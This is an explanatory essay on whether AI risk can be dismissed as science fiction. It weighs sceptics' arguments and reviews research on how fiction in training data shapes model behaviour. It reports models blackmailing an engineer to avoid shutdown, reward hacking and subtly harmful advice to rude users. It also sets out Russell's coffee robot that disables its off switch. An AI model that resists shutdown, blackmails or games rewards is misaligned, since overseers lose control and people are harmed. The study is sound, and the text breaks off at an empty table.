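# Dismissing AI risk as science fiction: the argument that worry about future machines is premature

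## What is being dismissed, and the claims the dismissal is made of

Since the early decades of computing, some scientists and writers have warned that machines may surpass people and escape human control. Others have answered that the worry is fanciful or too early to be useful. People who give this answer usually combine several arguments that do not all support the same conclusion.

Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, argued in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (2017) that every doomsday scenario depends on a long series of conditions, and that the disaster won't happen if any one of them fails. He thought people who imagined these scenarios were projecting human drives, such as the urge to dominate, onto computers, and he doubted that a machine without emotions could "want" anything. He concluded that there is plenty of time to build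 fail-safe systems, because AI has developed more slowly than people predicted and no prophecy of apocalypse has yet come true.

Three years earlier, Stephen Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek had replied in The Independent's *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* (2014) that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be humanity's worst mistake. They argued that if an advanced alien civilisation sent word that it would arrive in a few decades, nobody would just tell it to call again on landing.

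The two pieces agree more than they seem to. Neither claims that a dangerous machine exists, and Shermer accepts that somebody will have to build the fail-safes. They disagree about when that work should start and what harm a delay would do.

### The terms, and the scenario

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can do most intellectual tasks as well as people can. Definitions vary, so a forecast of when AGI will arrive means little without the definition it uses. Superintelligence is a machine far more capable than the best people in almost every field, including planning and persuasion. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend.

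An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that writers on both sides use the phrase loosely. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in AI development.) Joy Buolamwini, a critic of the focus on extinction, moves between lethal weapons, individual deaths and structural violence. Yoshua Bengio, who worries about extinction, treats "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as near synonyms. This matters because lesser catastrophes could still happen even if extinction were shown to be unlikely, and proof that AI already hurts people would not make extinction more likely.

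Swoboda and colleagues distinguish two routes to disaster. People may misuse AI, for instance to design a pathogen, or have accidents with it. Or an AI system may pursue goals that conflict with human interests, which is the scenario critics usually mean when they talk of science fiction. In this scenario, designers find it hard to specify what they want, as King Midas did. The system adopts instrumental goals, which help with almost any aim, such as staying switched on or gaining resources. It enters recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the building of better AI systems. By the time people notice a problem and try to correct it, the system resists and is capable enough to succeed.

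All of this concerns future machines. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current systems cannot cause a loss of human control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). These systems would first have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight and resisting shutdown.

The dispute is old. The novelist Samuel Butler wrote of machine supremacy in 1863, and Alan Turing returned to the idea in 1951. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the computer scientist Arthur Samuel argued over it in 1960, and the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Stone (2025), in *Science fiction warned AI could end humanity*, goes back to the 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The engineer Bill Joy published a warning in 2000, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published his book *Superintelligence* in 2014.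 Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* adds the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause and the one-sentence statement on extinction that followed two months later. A call for a ban on superintelligence came in October 2025. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon left the AI company Anthropic with a public warning. Messer (2026), in *The death of humanity*, replied in October that no such death was coming. In November, Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, distinguished AI safety from AI doom.

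### Four theses that often travel together

"Don't worry about it" can mean that the danger is impossible, improbable, premature to address, or harmful to discuss, and each claim needs a different kind of evidence.

To show that the danger is impossible, a sceptic needs a law of nature, a proof, or some ingredient of intelligence that no machine could have. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a survey of sceptical writing, quotes Richard Loosemore's logical argument that the scenarios are incoherent, because so unstable an AI could never become intelligent enough to be dangerous. Hawking and his co-authors answered the physical version of the impossibility claim in The Independent, writing that no law of physics stops particles from computing better than they do in a human brain. This doesn't show that such a machine can be engineered, but it shifts the burden of proof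 to the sceptic. Alan Winfield, the engineering professor whom Shermer quotes in his own support, abandons the claim of impossibility and calls the risk "not impossible" but improbable.

Improbability is a matter of degree, so calling a risk improbable requires estimates, a track record and a threshold. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming as threats that were each predicted to end civilisation and have not. The essay also acknowledges that each prediction has its own reasoning, which should be judged separately. A threshold is harder to set, because a two percent chance of extinction is improbable, yet a two percent chance of a crash would be intolerable in an aircraft. The period matters too. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) rejects extinction by 2030, which leaves open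 extinction by 2060, and he accepts that AI carries many real risks.

Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* calls the percentages that AI researchers give for extinction guesswork, and "science fiction" for now, but adds that it would be unwise to discount the fears completely. That seems right. If the probability is unknowable, a confident low figure is as unjustified as a confident high one, even though it can be tempting to treat an unknown probability as a low one.

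Whether concern is premature depends on how long the machines will take to arrive and how long preparation will take, so even a good forecast of arrival is not enough to settle the question. If the machines are forty years away, safety work that takes ten years can wait thirty years, but work that takes fifty should have started ten years ago.

The claim that discussing future AI risk does harm is about people, budgets and laws. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, fear that a focus on distant extinction may keep society from dealing with disruption today. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, accuses large AI firms of flooding public debate with potential future risks. Either complaint could be correct even if the danger were real and close, so neither is evidence that the danger is unreal.

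A speaker can therefore give up one claim and still argue from another, as the science writer Philip Ball did recently. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), Ball criticised people in the industry because most of their predictions had been wrong. The same autumn, in Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, he set numbers and probabilities aside and argued that the real counter-argument lay in how the debate was framed. The Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) denies that AI is poised to extinguish humankind, cites researchers at the RAND Corporation who say that extinction threats "cannot be ruled out", and complains that the warnings distract from job losses and the environmental damage of data centres.

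A person can honestly hold several of these views at once, or change their mind. Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, once responded to Hawking by asking whether humans wouldn't notice and switch the computers off. Swoboda and colleagues note that by 2023 he was himself describing AI as an existential risk, though through malicious use. The problem arises when people carry their confidence in one thesis over to another, such as from "not by 2030" to "never".

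### The argument, claim by claim

Put together from its usual parts, the full argument looks like this.

1. The idea comes from fiction. Novels and films supplied the picture of rebellious machines, and people now mistake it for a forecast. (This is the science-fiction charge.)
2. Machines do only what they are told. An opinion article in China Daily (2026) describes an AI accused of sinister behaviour as "merely doing what it was programmed to do".
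3. Capable machines are distant. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared the worry to fretting about overpopulation on Mars.
4. Nothing useful can be done yet. The computer scientist Michael Littman likened safety work on AGI to designing airbags before anyone has thought of cars.
5. There will be warning. Smaller failures will come first, and people will react to them as they did, at least in part, to the incidents of 2026.
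6. The scenario needs a long chain of assumptions. Winfield lists five: people build a human-equivalent AI, it comes to understand its own workings, it improves itself into a superintelligence, it starts consuming resources, and nobody manages to pull the plug. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, attacks a shorter chain, from intelligence explosion to superintelligence to lethal misalignment.
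7. Attention is scarce, and speculative risks take it from harms that are happening now. (This is the distraction argument.)

Therefore, do not worry now.

The conclusion that worry is premature is a judgment about whether effort now is worthwhile, and a rough formula shows which claims it depends on. Let *p* be the probability of the disaster and *L* the loss it would bring. Let *r* be the share of the risk that people remove by starting now instead of later, and *c* the good that the same effort would do elsewhere. Starting now is worthwhile if *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *c*, so the conclusion is correct only if the product is smaller than *c*.

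The fictional origin of an idea changes none of these quantities. At most, it is a reason to distrust someone's estimate of *p*. Obedient machines and long chains do affect *p*, but because *L* is so large, they would have to bring *p* very close to zero to settle the matter alone. Even perfect obedience cannot do that, because people can give a machine bad or careless orders.

Sceptics rely most on the claim that the machines are far off, but distance is not a separate term in the formula. It affects *r* by making two other claims more believable: that nothing useful can be done yet, so early work is wasted, and that there will be warning, so later work will be enough. If either claim is entirely true, and any warning comes early enough for people to act on it, *r* is zero and the conclusion follows, whatever the date. A sceptic who admits that the danger is possible and more than negligible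 therefore needs one of these two claims. The prematurity argument, the case for waiting because the machines are distant or too little understood, depends on them.

The claim that attention is scarce affects *c*. It can justify ranking some problems above others, and it can tip a close decision. But it can't justify making no effort at all without support from the other claims and evidence that the two causes compete.

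One variant reaches nearly the same conclusion without a forecast. Swoboda and colleagues call it the Argument from Human Frailty and reconstruct it from interviews and newspaper articles. Its first premise is that AI threatens humanity only in combination with human failings, such as recklessness, ignorance or malice. Reducing those failings would therefore reduce the risk, and there are good reasons to reduce them anyway, so there is little need to devote significant resources to scenarios of machine takeover. Swoboda and colleagues mainly object that the first premise is either false or trivial. It is false if researchers working separately, none of them at fault, could together produce something dangerous. If the defender calls that a human failing too, every technological harm becomes one, and the premise is trivially true. Working out which failings matter most may also require studying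 takeover scenarios, which the argument was meant to make unnecessary.

### A survey of the sceptics, by their opponents

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy compiled the widest collection of these positions, drawing on well over a hundred sources, many of them blog posts, interviews and magazine columns. They sort the material under ten headings. The right-hand column matches each heading to the four theses above.

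| Heading in the survey | What it contains | Closest thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Crux of Time Illusion | Superintelligence is decades or centuries away | Premature |
| We Are Unsure About Something, Thus Don't Worry | No known path leads to AGI; safety work must wait for the machine | Premature, improbable |
| Something Else Takes Priority | Bias, unemployment, war and climate change matter more | Harmful to discuss |
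| "Something" Is Impossible Illusion | Nobody can build AGI, or progress will level off | Impossible, improbable |
| We Will Be in Control / The Danger is Not AI | AI is a tool; its users are the danger | Improbable |
| Giving Up on Even Trying & Large Assumptions of Faith | Control is hopeless, or clever machines will be kind | Mixed |
| "Negative Anthropocentricism" | Machines lack the emotions, bodies or drives that a threat requires | Impossible |
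| Gatekeeping, Ad Hominem, Authority Bias | Only people who build AI may judge it; the worried want money | None; about the speakers |
| Using History to Predict the Unpredictable Future | Society has coped with every earlier technology | Improbable |
| Miscellaneous | Fear invites bad regulation; the topic is science fiction | Mixed |

The survey is a useful catalogue that names a defender for nearly every claim in the numbered argument, but its classification is openly partisan. According to the abstract, it sorts skeptical views "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", which assumes from the start that they are mistaken. In the introduction, the survey separates denialism from a more respectable skepticism, but it counts as denialists those who hold that the benefits of AI far outweigh the risks, a view compatible with taking the risks seriously. Its ten headings then mix the two groups.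 The survey also promises in the introduction to reveal the critics' motivations, but later admits that it cannot in good faith comment on hidden motives. The survey closes by urging readers to "call out" skepticism wherever they find it.

Some of the replies also don't address the objection. The survey answers Shermer's chain of conditions by saying that AI is already harmful and that the right machine in the wrong hands is a disaster. That may be true, but it doesn't change the probability that all of his conditions hold. Elsewhere the survey multiplies "the tiniest probability" by infinity and concludes that the mathematics is against the sceptics. With an infinite *L*, the formula above would justify worry about anything. A footnote mentions Pascal's Wager, the argument that an infinite prize makes any bet worth taking, and allows that the point may be weak.

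The sorting puts some unexpected people among the sceptics. Hugo de Garis is included for arguing that nobody could align a machine so far above human understanding, which is a reason for more alarm. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah is also included. He put the chance of things going well by default at 90 percent, which still leaves a 10 percent chance that they do not.

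## What calling a risk "science fiction" does and does not show

The science-fiction charge starts with a claim about history, based on a handful of famous stories. In 1863 Samuel Butler applied the four-year-old theory of natural selection to machinery in "Darwin among the Machines", a letter to a New Zealand newspaper. He urged people, half in jest, to destroy their machines before the machines ruled them. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), the people of an imaginary country have largely done so. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot" for artificial workers, who revolt and kill nearly everyone. Isaac Asimov grew tired of this plot and named the fear behind it the "Frankenstein complex". He gave his own robots built-in laws against harming people, though many of his stories are about how those laws misfire. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, a spaceship's computer, HAL 9000,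 turns on the astronauts when they plan to disconnect it. In *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer network has started a nuclear war and hunts the survivors.

Scientists reached similar ideas by other routes. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025), a hostile survey of speculation about AI, traces the idea of runaway AI to the mathematician John von Neumann, who considered and rejected it in the 1940s. I. J. Good developed it two decades later, and Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, took it further. The claim that the idea came from science fiction is therefore about half right historically.

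U.S. News & World Report asked Norbert Wiener in a February 1964 interview, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, whether it was science fiction to talk about "thinking robots" taking over the earth. Wiener said that it was, unless people got the idea of leaving everything to "Tin Mike", his nickname for the machine. He did not expect computers to learn more than people for a long time, if ever. The danger he saw was "intellectual laziness", and he gave a military example. Planners might train a computer on war games and give it a formal criterion for winning that differed from what they really wanted. The computer could then, without hating anybody, win the war technically and destroy everything.

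Wiener himself also used the label. When the interviewer asked what a computer with a memory made of gene-like substances could do, he replied that the answer would sound too much like science fiction, and that anything he said would be "hopelessly premature". Yet he had just guessed that engineers would be using such memories within the next decade or so. That guess was wrong, but his warning about badly chosen criteria did not depend on it.

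### Origin and truth

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. The standard counterexample is the atomic bomb, since H. G. Wells described "atomic bombs" in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, thirty-one years before Hiroshima. He got most of the details wrong (his bombs go on exploding for days), but anyone who had dismissed the weapon itself as a novelist's invention would have been mistaken. People often add the submarine, which is a weaker example. Jules Verne's *Nautilus* of 1870 was far more advanced than any vessel of its time, but inventors had been building crude submarines for generations, and one had sunk a warship in the American Civil War.

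A sceptic can fairly answer that these examples were chosen because they came true. Novelists also imagined time machines and antigravity, which nobody has built. The examples show that an idea from fiction can turn out to be right, but not that coming from fiction makes an idea more likely to be right.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the point exact. Let *D* be the claim that advanced AI would escape human control, and let *S* be the fact that many stories about this exist. Then:

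odds of *D* after learning *S* = odds of *D* before × P(*S* given *D*) ÷ P(*S* given not-*D*)

Novelists would have written about rebellious machines whether or not such machines were possible, because rebellion makes a good plot. The probability that these stories would exist is therefore nearly the same in either case, so the likelihood ratio is close to one and the stories barely change the odds that such machines are possible. It is a mistake to treat *The Terminator* as evidence either for or against the risk.

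Calling a risk "science fiction" is a legitimate objection only when a person's sole reason for fearing AI is a film. It should then lower that person's confidence, though the fear may still be correct. The objection doesn't answer arguments that don't depend on fiction, such as the argument that a system could be given a misstated goal and resist correction. A sceptic has to answer that argument on its merits, and it may still turn out to be a bad one.

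Grba does this in places. He objects that Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, takes the possibility of such a machine as "obviously plausible" and never explains how it would emerge. That criticises a premise, and its strength doesn't depend on whether the scenario resembles fiction. Grba is less convincing when he argues that software built to optimise a fixed goal would have no reason to make domination its ultimate purpose, because Bostrom treats control over people and resources only as an instrumental goal. Grba himself finds it plausible that engineers might irreversibly entrust critical tasks to powerful systems before they have adequate controls, which is close to what Wiener feared in 1964.

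An argument can also have a film in its title without depending on the film. "Don't Fear the Terminator", an article by the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, is about whether machines would have any drive to dominate, and its argument would be just as strong or weak under another title.

### What stories do to judgment

The best version of the charge comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he complained that when he raised advanced AI, people answered more than half the time with *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He objects that a story, however careful its author, is never an attempt at analysis, because it cannot contain a probability distribution. A forecaster can assign probabilities to several outcomes or admit to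 not knowing, but a novelist has to pick one. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody in which a man enters an alien spacecraft holding a titanium sword with 30 percent probability and an iron crowbar with 20 percent.

The detail in a science fiction story makes its scenario feel as if somebody has already examined it. Yudkowsky explains the problem by measuring evidence in bits, each of which halves the number of equally likely possibilities. Suppose there are 2<sup>100</sup> ways the future of AI might go. Ninety-eight bits of evidence would reduce these to four, and two more would pick out one. The figures are only an illustration, but they show that nearly all the evidence is needed to find the few possibilities that deserve attention. A person who starts by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has skipped that step, and can go on to argue for or against the film's scenario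 without noticing.

Writers also choose plots that people will enjoy. Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom's observation that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning, although that may be much more probable than heroes beating an army of robots. Fiction makes the machines too human, because an audience needs a villain whose resentment or wish for revenge it can understand. Michael Shermer's complaint about projecting human drives onto computers is fair for many films about robots. But fiction also makes the danger seem too easy to survive, because marching robots are an enemy that people can see, fight and probably defeat.

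How strongly films affect what people believe is less clear. Yudkowsky argues that if glimpsing a single word can shift probability estimates, a two-hour film must do far more damage. He cites no experiment on films, and some of the best-known studies of this kind of priming have since failed to replicate. He is more persuasive when he draws on everyday observation. Audiences evidently don't take the *Terminator* films for prophecy, since nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the films. Yet the story is still the example that comes to mind, and people ask, "But didn't that lead to nuclear war in The Terminator?", as though the film were a historical case.

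People can mistake fiction for evidence when it supports their hopes as well as their fears. Yudkowsky admits doing this himself. In a discussion of whether brain-computer links would raise intelligence much, somebody cited a character in a Vinge novel who had such technology and did not seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, and only then remembered that the character did not exist. Asimov's robots are likewise no evidence that engineers can write laws that keep a machine safe, nor are the kindly computers of optimistic fiction evidence that intelligence brings kindness.

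The science fiction scholar Isabella Hermann, whom Grba quotes at length, says the genre starts from a "novum", a fictional novelty that must be imaginable within the world of the story but need not be possible outside it. Grba concludes that fictional AI can supply metaphors and thought experiments but not valid forecasts or assessments of technology. He applies this both to the industry's promises of superintelligence and immortality and to its warnings.

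Grba also argues that fiction influences research. Science fiction has inspired several generations of engineers, some universities use it to teach computer science, and in his view it "sweetens" certain ideas whether or not they are valid. He doesn't measure the effect, and his remarks on the emotional immaturity of computer scientists don't help his case. Still, at least one example of such influence is well documented. The physicist Leo Szilard read Wells's novel in 1932 and conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. He later recalled that he kept his patent secret because he knew from reading Wells what a chain reaction would mean.

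### Stories in the training data

Fiction can influence a language model directly. A developer first pretrains the model to predict text from an enormous collection that includes novels, film plots, news and papers about AI risk. In post-training, the developer teaches it to solve problems and behave as a helpful assistant. Some researchers suspect that a model trained on many accounts of treacherous AI may learn to predict that an AI will be treacherous, and then act that way itself. They call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

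The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of machine takeover, has an obvious interest in whether stories about misbehaving AI make AI misbehave, since critics have told it to stop writing them. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the group discusses an experiment, reported by Hu at Anthropic in 2025, that trained Anthropic's model Claude on invented documents. One set described Claude as well behaved, and the other described it as a habitual reward hacker, meaning a system that games the measure of success instead of doing the task. Claude was more likely to cheat on a hard task after training on the second set, but the tendency dropped sharply after any post-training that addressed behaviour. The group concluded that the effect is real but requires unusually prominent documents and little later correction, and that post-training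 has far more influence than stories do.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training four versions of a small language model (6.9 billion parameters) from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one version on ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, including unfavourable mentions of fictional machines such as HAL 9000, which removed about 9 percent of the pretraining documents. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus about 1 percent of synthetic documents about AI systems facing high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved badly in one version's documents and well in the other's.

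They then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions, one aligned and one misaligned. The misaligned action usually offered some advantage, such as avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents had covered situations similar to about two thirds of the scenarios. The rest came from a textbook and had no matching documents. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

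| What the model read | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus stories and reports of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus stories and reports of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones. Extra accounts of misbehaviour raised the rate by six points where the documents closely matched the test, and had no effect elsewhere. A model choosing at random would score 50 percent, so even the 51 percent does not show a settled preference for harm. The filtered model is better evidence that ordinary text matters, because removing discussion of AI lowered the rate on both sets. But the filter removed news and technical papers along with the fiction, and the synthetic documents mixed the genres too. If reading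 about bad AI does harm, the experiment does not show that fiction is more to blame than safety research. Tice and colleagues also trained each version only once, because of the cost, so they could not measure how much the results would vary by chance.

The differences remained after post-training. When the researchers instructed the finished models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9 percent of the time, against 34 percent for the one trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on extra accounts of misbehaviour also did better than the ordinary one, which is the opposite of what we would expect if fiction simply corrupted models. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later.

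A larger test gave less support to either side. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), researchers used three copies of a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 of the same good documents, another on 230,000 of the bad ones, and the third on neither. They then trained all three to reason, without any safety training that might have hidden the effect. On multiple-choice questions like those of Tice and colleagues, the copies ranked in the expected order, though with smaller gaps. In more realistic conversations, there was little consistent difference between the copies trained on good and bad documents, and both were at least as well aligned as the copy trained on neither. In tests where the model acted as an agent, the three averages did not differ significantly. OpenAI cautions that there may have been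 too little text, or that it may have come too late in training.

Anthropic has made the most direct claim that science fiction contributes to AI misbehavior. In tests that it published in 2025, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes Claude's blackmail mainly to a gap in its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations and hardly covered situations in which the model uses tools and acts for itself. The paper suggests that in such a situation, Claude took the prompt for the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on expectations about how an AI behaves, which it had learned in pretraining, "most likely" from science fiction. In a related test, Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits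 this explanation.

The researchers then trained experimental models on invented stories about an AI with good values. The stories had nothing to do with blackmail, but they reduced misbehaviour. In a larger experiment, similar stories combined with documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the character it wants Claude to have, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. This is good evidence that stories can improve a model, but it doesn't establish that stories caused the problem, because the experiments added good fiction without removing the bad. A small set of conversations in which Claude advised people on ethical dilemmas, with no robots in them, also nearly eliminated misbehaviour on the tests. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces Claude’s ‘Blackmail’ Behavior to Online AI Narratives*, Anthropic wrote on X that it believed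 the "original source" of the behaviour was internet text portraying AI as evil. That explanation leaves out the gap in the safety training, which the company's own researchers held largely responsible.

Stories may influence a model's behavior even if they contain no robots. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes training GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 short stories in which every character is human. In 100 of them, someone insults a helpful adviser, who stays friendly in tone but begins to give subtly harmful advice. After training, the model gave harmful advice in 16 percent of conversations with a user who turned rude, and in none with a user who stayed polite. A model trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice to rude users in 0.9 percent of cases. The conversations differed from the stories in wording and situation, so the model had not simply copied phrases.

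In further experiments with another model, the researchers gave helpful characters one odd habit and dismissive characters a different one. The model showed the helpful characters' habit in about half of the test conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about a tenth. It learned mainly from the characters it most resembled. If this holds for fictional machines, HAL, who is courteous and competent before he starts killing people, would be a worse influence than the Terminator. Nobody has tested that, and the stories in these experiments were short, artificial and concentrated in a final round of training, whereas a few novels would be scattered through text from a large part of the internet.

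These results require a small correction to the argument from Bayes' rule. The ratio was close to one because novelists would have written the same stories whatever machines turned out to be like, and because the stories had no effect on the machines. The second condition no longer holds completely. If accounts of treacherous AI make treachery slightly more likely, their existence is very weak evidence of danger, and the fictional origin of the idea can affect *p*, the probability of the disaster. On present evidence the effect is modest and depends heavily on later training. The results also give the sceptic some support, since a model that blackmails because it is continuing a thriller has not shown that it values its own survival. The motive matters for predicting what the model will do elsewhere, but an agent with access to real email could do the same damage with either motive.

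AI Futures Project pointed out that the effect also offers a remedy. If bad examples teach bad behaviour, developers can filter them out of the training data or outnumber them with good ones, without anyone having to stop discussing the danger. One of the group's members later said he was joking when he suggested solving alignment by writing a few thousand books about well-behaved AI. A passage of his in *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment* describes how the founders of an "AI fiction publishing house" then offered to produce them. Tice and colleagues thank one such supplier, Hyperstition, for hundreds of thousands of stories used in some of their experiments.

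## The claim that machines do only what they are told

In December 1959 Norbert Wiener gave a lecture in Chicago about learning machines, and the journal Science published a version the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He began by entirely rejecting the popular opinion that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody has put into it. People took this opinion to mean that a machine must always remain under its maker's control. Wiener complained that many had therefore "pooh-poohed the dangers" and flatly contradicted Samuel Butler's prediction that machines might come to control mankind.

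Wiener's first evidence came from checkers. The simplest game-playing programs score each possible move with fixed weights, such as so many points for a captured piece and so many for mobility, and play the move with the highest score. A learning program also periodically reviews its past games and changes the weights to fit the games it won. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, a checkers program could beat its programmer, although it was still clumsy in the end game. The programmer had chosen which factors the program could weigh, but not the final weights or the tactics. Wiener thought such a program had already escaped its maker's "completely effective control".

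His second argument was about speed. He allowed that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build. But a fast machine can finish its task long before anyone has worked out what it was doing, and by then criticism is useless. This can happen even if the machine is no more intelligent than its owner. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which could bankrupt its owner with unsalable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier. In the war-game example, which he used again in 1964, a badly chosen rule for victory could lead to a country's destruction. He concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they "really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

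### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel, who worked at IBM and whose own checkers program regularly beat him, replied with a refutation in Science on 16 September 1960. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote, in a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that has not gone in. Its apparent intentions are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these, following rules specified by the programmer". Samuel thought that anyone who disagreed must either believe in magic or think the human will is an illusion.

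Samuel and Wiener were answering different questions. Samuel asked where a machine's intentions come from, and his answer was reasonable for the machines of 1960. Wiener asked whether people would want the results, and whether they could stop the machine in time if they did not. The bottle factory bankrupts its owner even though it fits everything Samuel says about machines. It has no will, the aim of making as many bottles as possible is the owner's, and keeping the line running through months without sales is a subsidiary intention that follows from that aim.

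Wiener's concern applied even to obedient machines. In an unpublished 1949 article for The New York Times, quoted in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, he predicted that machines would do what we ask and "not what we ought to ask them to do".

The statement that nothing comes out which has not gone in can also mean two things. It can mean that a program's output follows from its instructions and data, which is true. But the theorems of geometry follow from the axioms in the same way, and a person can know the axioms without knowing all the theorems. The statement would be reassuring only if it meant that the programmer foresaw and wanted the result, and Samuel presumably did not foresee the moves that beat him.

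Samuel gave Fortune magazine a better argument. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, reports that Samuel expected machines to modify their own rules and even design more powerful machines, but only after people had shown them how. Showing them would take more understanding than the machines had, so people would stay in control. He allowed one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that might act independently of its makers. He thought building a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a coronary on the same night.

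This prediction has turned out badly. Burck describes early work on the approach Samuel thought unpromising, including the Perceptron, a machine that learned to recognise letters by adjusting the strength of its connections. Today's language models descend from that work, though they are not copies of a brain. Their developers specify a training procedure that sets billions of connection strengths, and the models have become capable even though nobody fully understands those strengths.

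Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In March 1981 he sent the mathematician P. R. Masani comments on an earlier, more cheerful paper by Wiener. Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had later developed an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and had not lived to see that his fears were "largely unjustified". Samuel had a point, since computers had done a great deal of good in those twenty years and had taken over nothing. But he also endorsed Wiener's 1952 remark that machines were dangerous because they were "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", not because they had a will of their own. The bottle factory is an example of this danger. By 1981 Samuel's disagreement with Wiener was mainly about how much harm such machines could do.

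### The robot that fetches coffee

The argument returned in 2019 in a form based on evolution rather than programming. *Don't Fear the Terminator*, by Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun in Scientific American, argued that intelligence is a means of reaching goals and does not supply them. Animals have a survival instinct because natural selection gave them one, and intelligence happened to help our primate ancestors gain dominance. Orangutans are intelligent too, but they live mostly alone and the females do not seek dominance. AI never went through natural selection, so in the article's view it will have whatever goals people give it. Steven Pinker had made the same point earlier that year in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, his essay in *Possible Minds*, a collection on Wiener's legacy. He wrote that being smart "is not the same as wanting something". If this is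 right, it weakens the comparison that Stephen Hawking and his co-authors drew between AI and an alien civilisation, because the aliens would have evolved and AI has not.

The argument shows that people shouldn't expect a machine to want power merely because it is clever, but not that machines will lack a reason to survive, because evolution may not be the only source of one. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed another in 2008. As *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) summarises him, any system that efficiently pursues a goal will tend to make itself more efficient, protect the goal from change, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Nobody has to program in these instrumental goals, because they follow from the main goal. A system that is switched off, for example, makes no further progress towards it.

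LeCun posted the article on Facebook, where Stuart Russell replied with an example recorded in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. In the example, a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing the button. Russell stressed that the robot needs no hatred, emotions or survival instinct to do this.

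In a milder version, the robot can only disable its own off switch. Suppose delivered coffee is worth 1, any other outcome is worth 0, and there is a 10 percent chance that someone will switch the robot off before the coffee arrives. If the robot leaves the switch alone, the expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. If disabling the switch has no downside and guarantees delivery, the expected value of doing so is 1. A robot that always takes the option with the highest expected value will therefore disable the switch. If the chance of shutdown is only one in a thousand, the expected values are 0.999 and 1, and the robot still disables the switch.

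The result depends on several assumptions, and the sceptics in the debate attacked most of them.

| Situation | Leave the switch alone | Disable it | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
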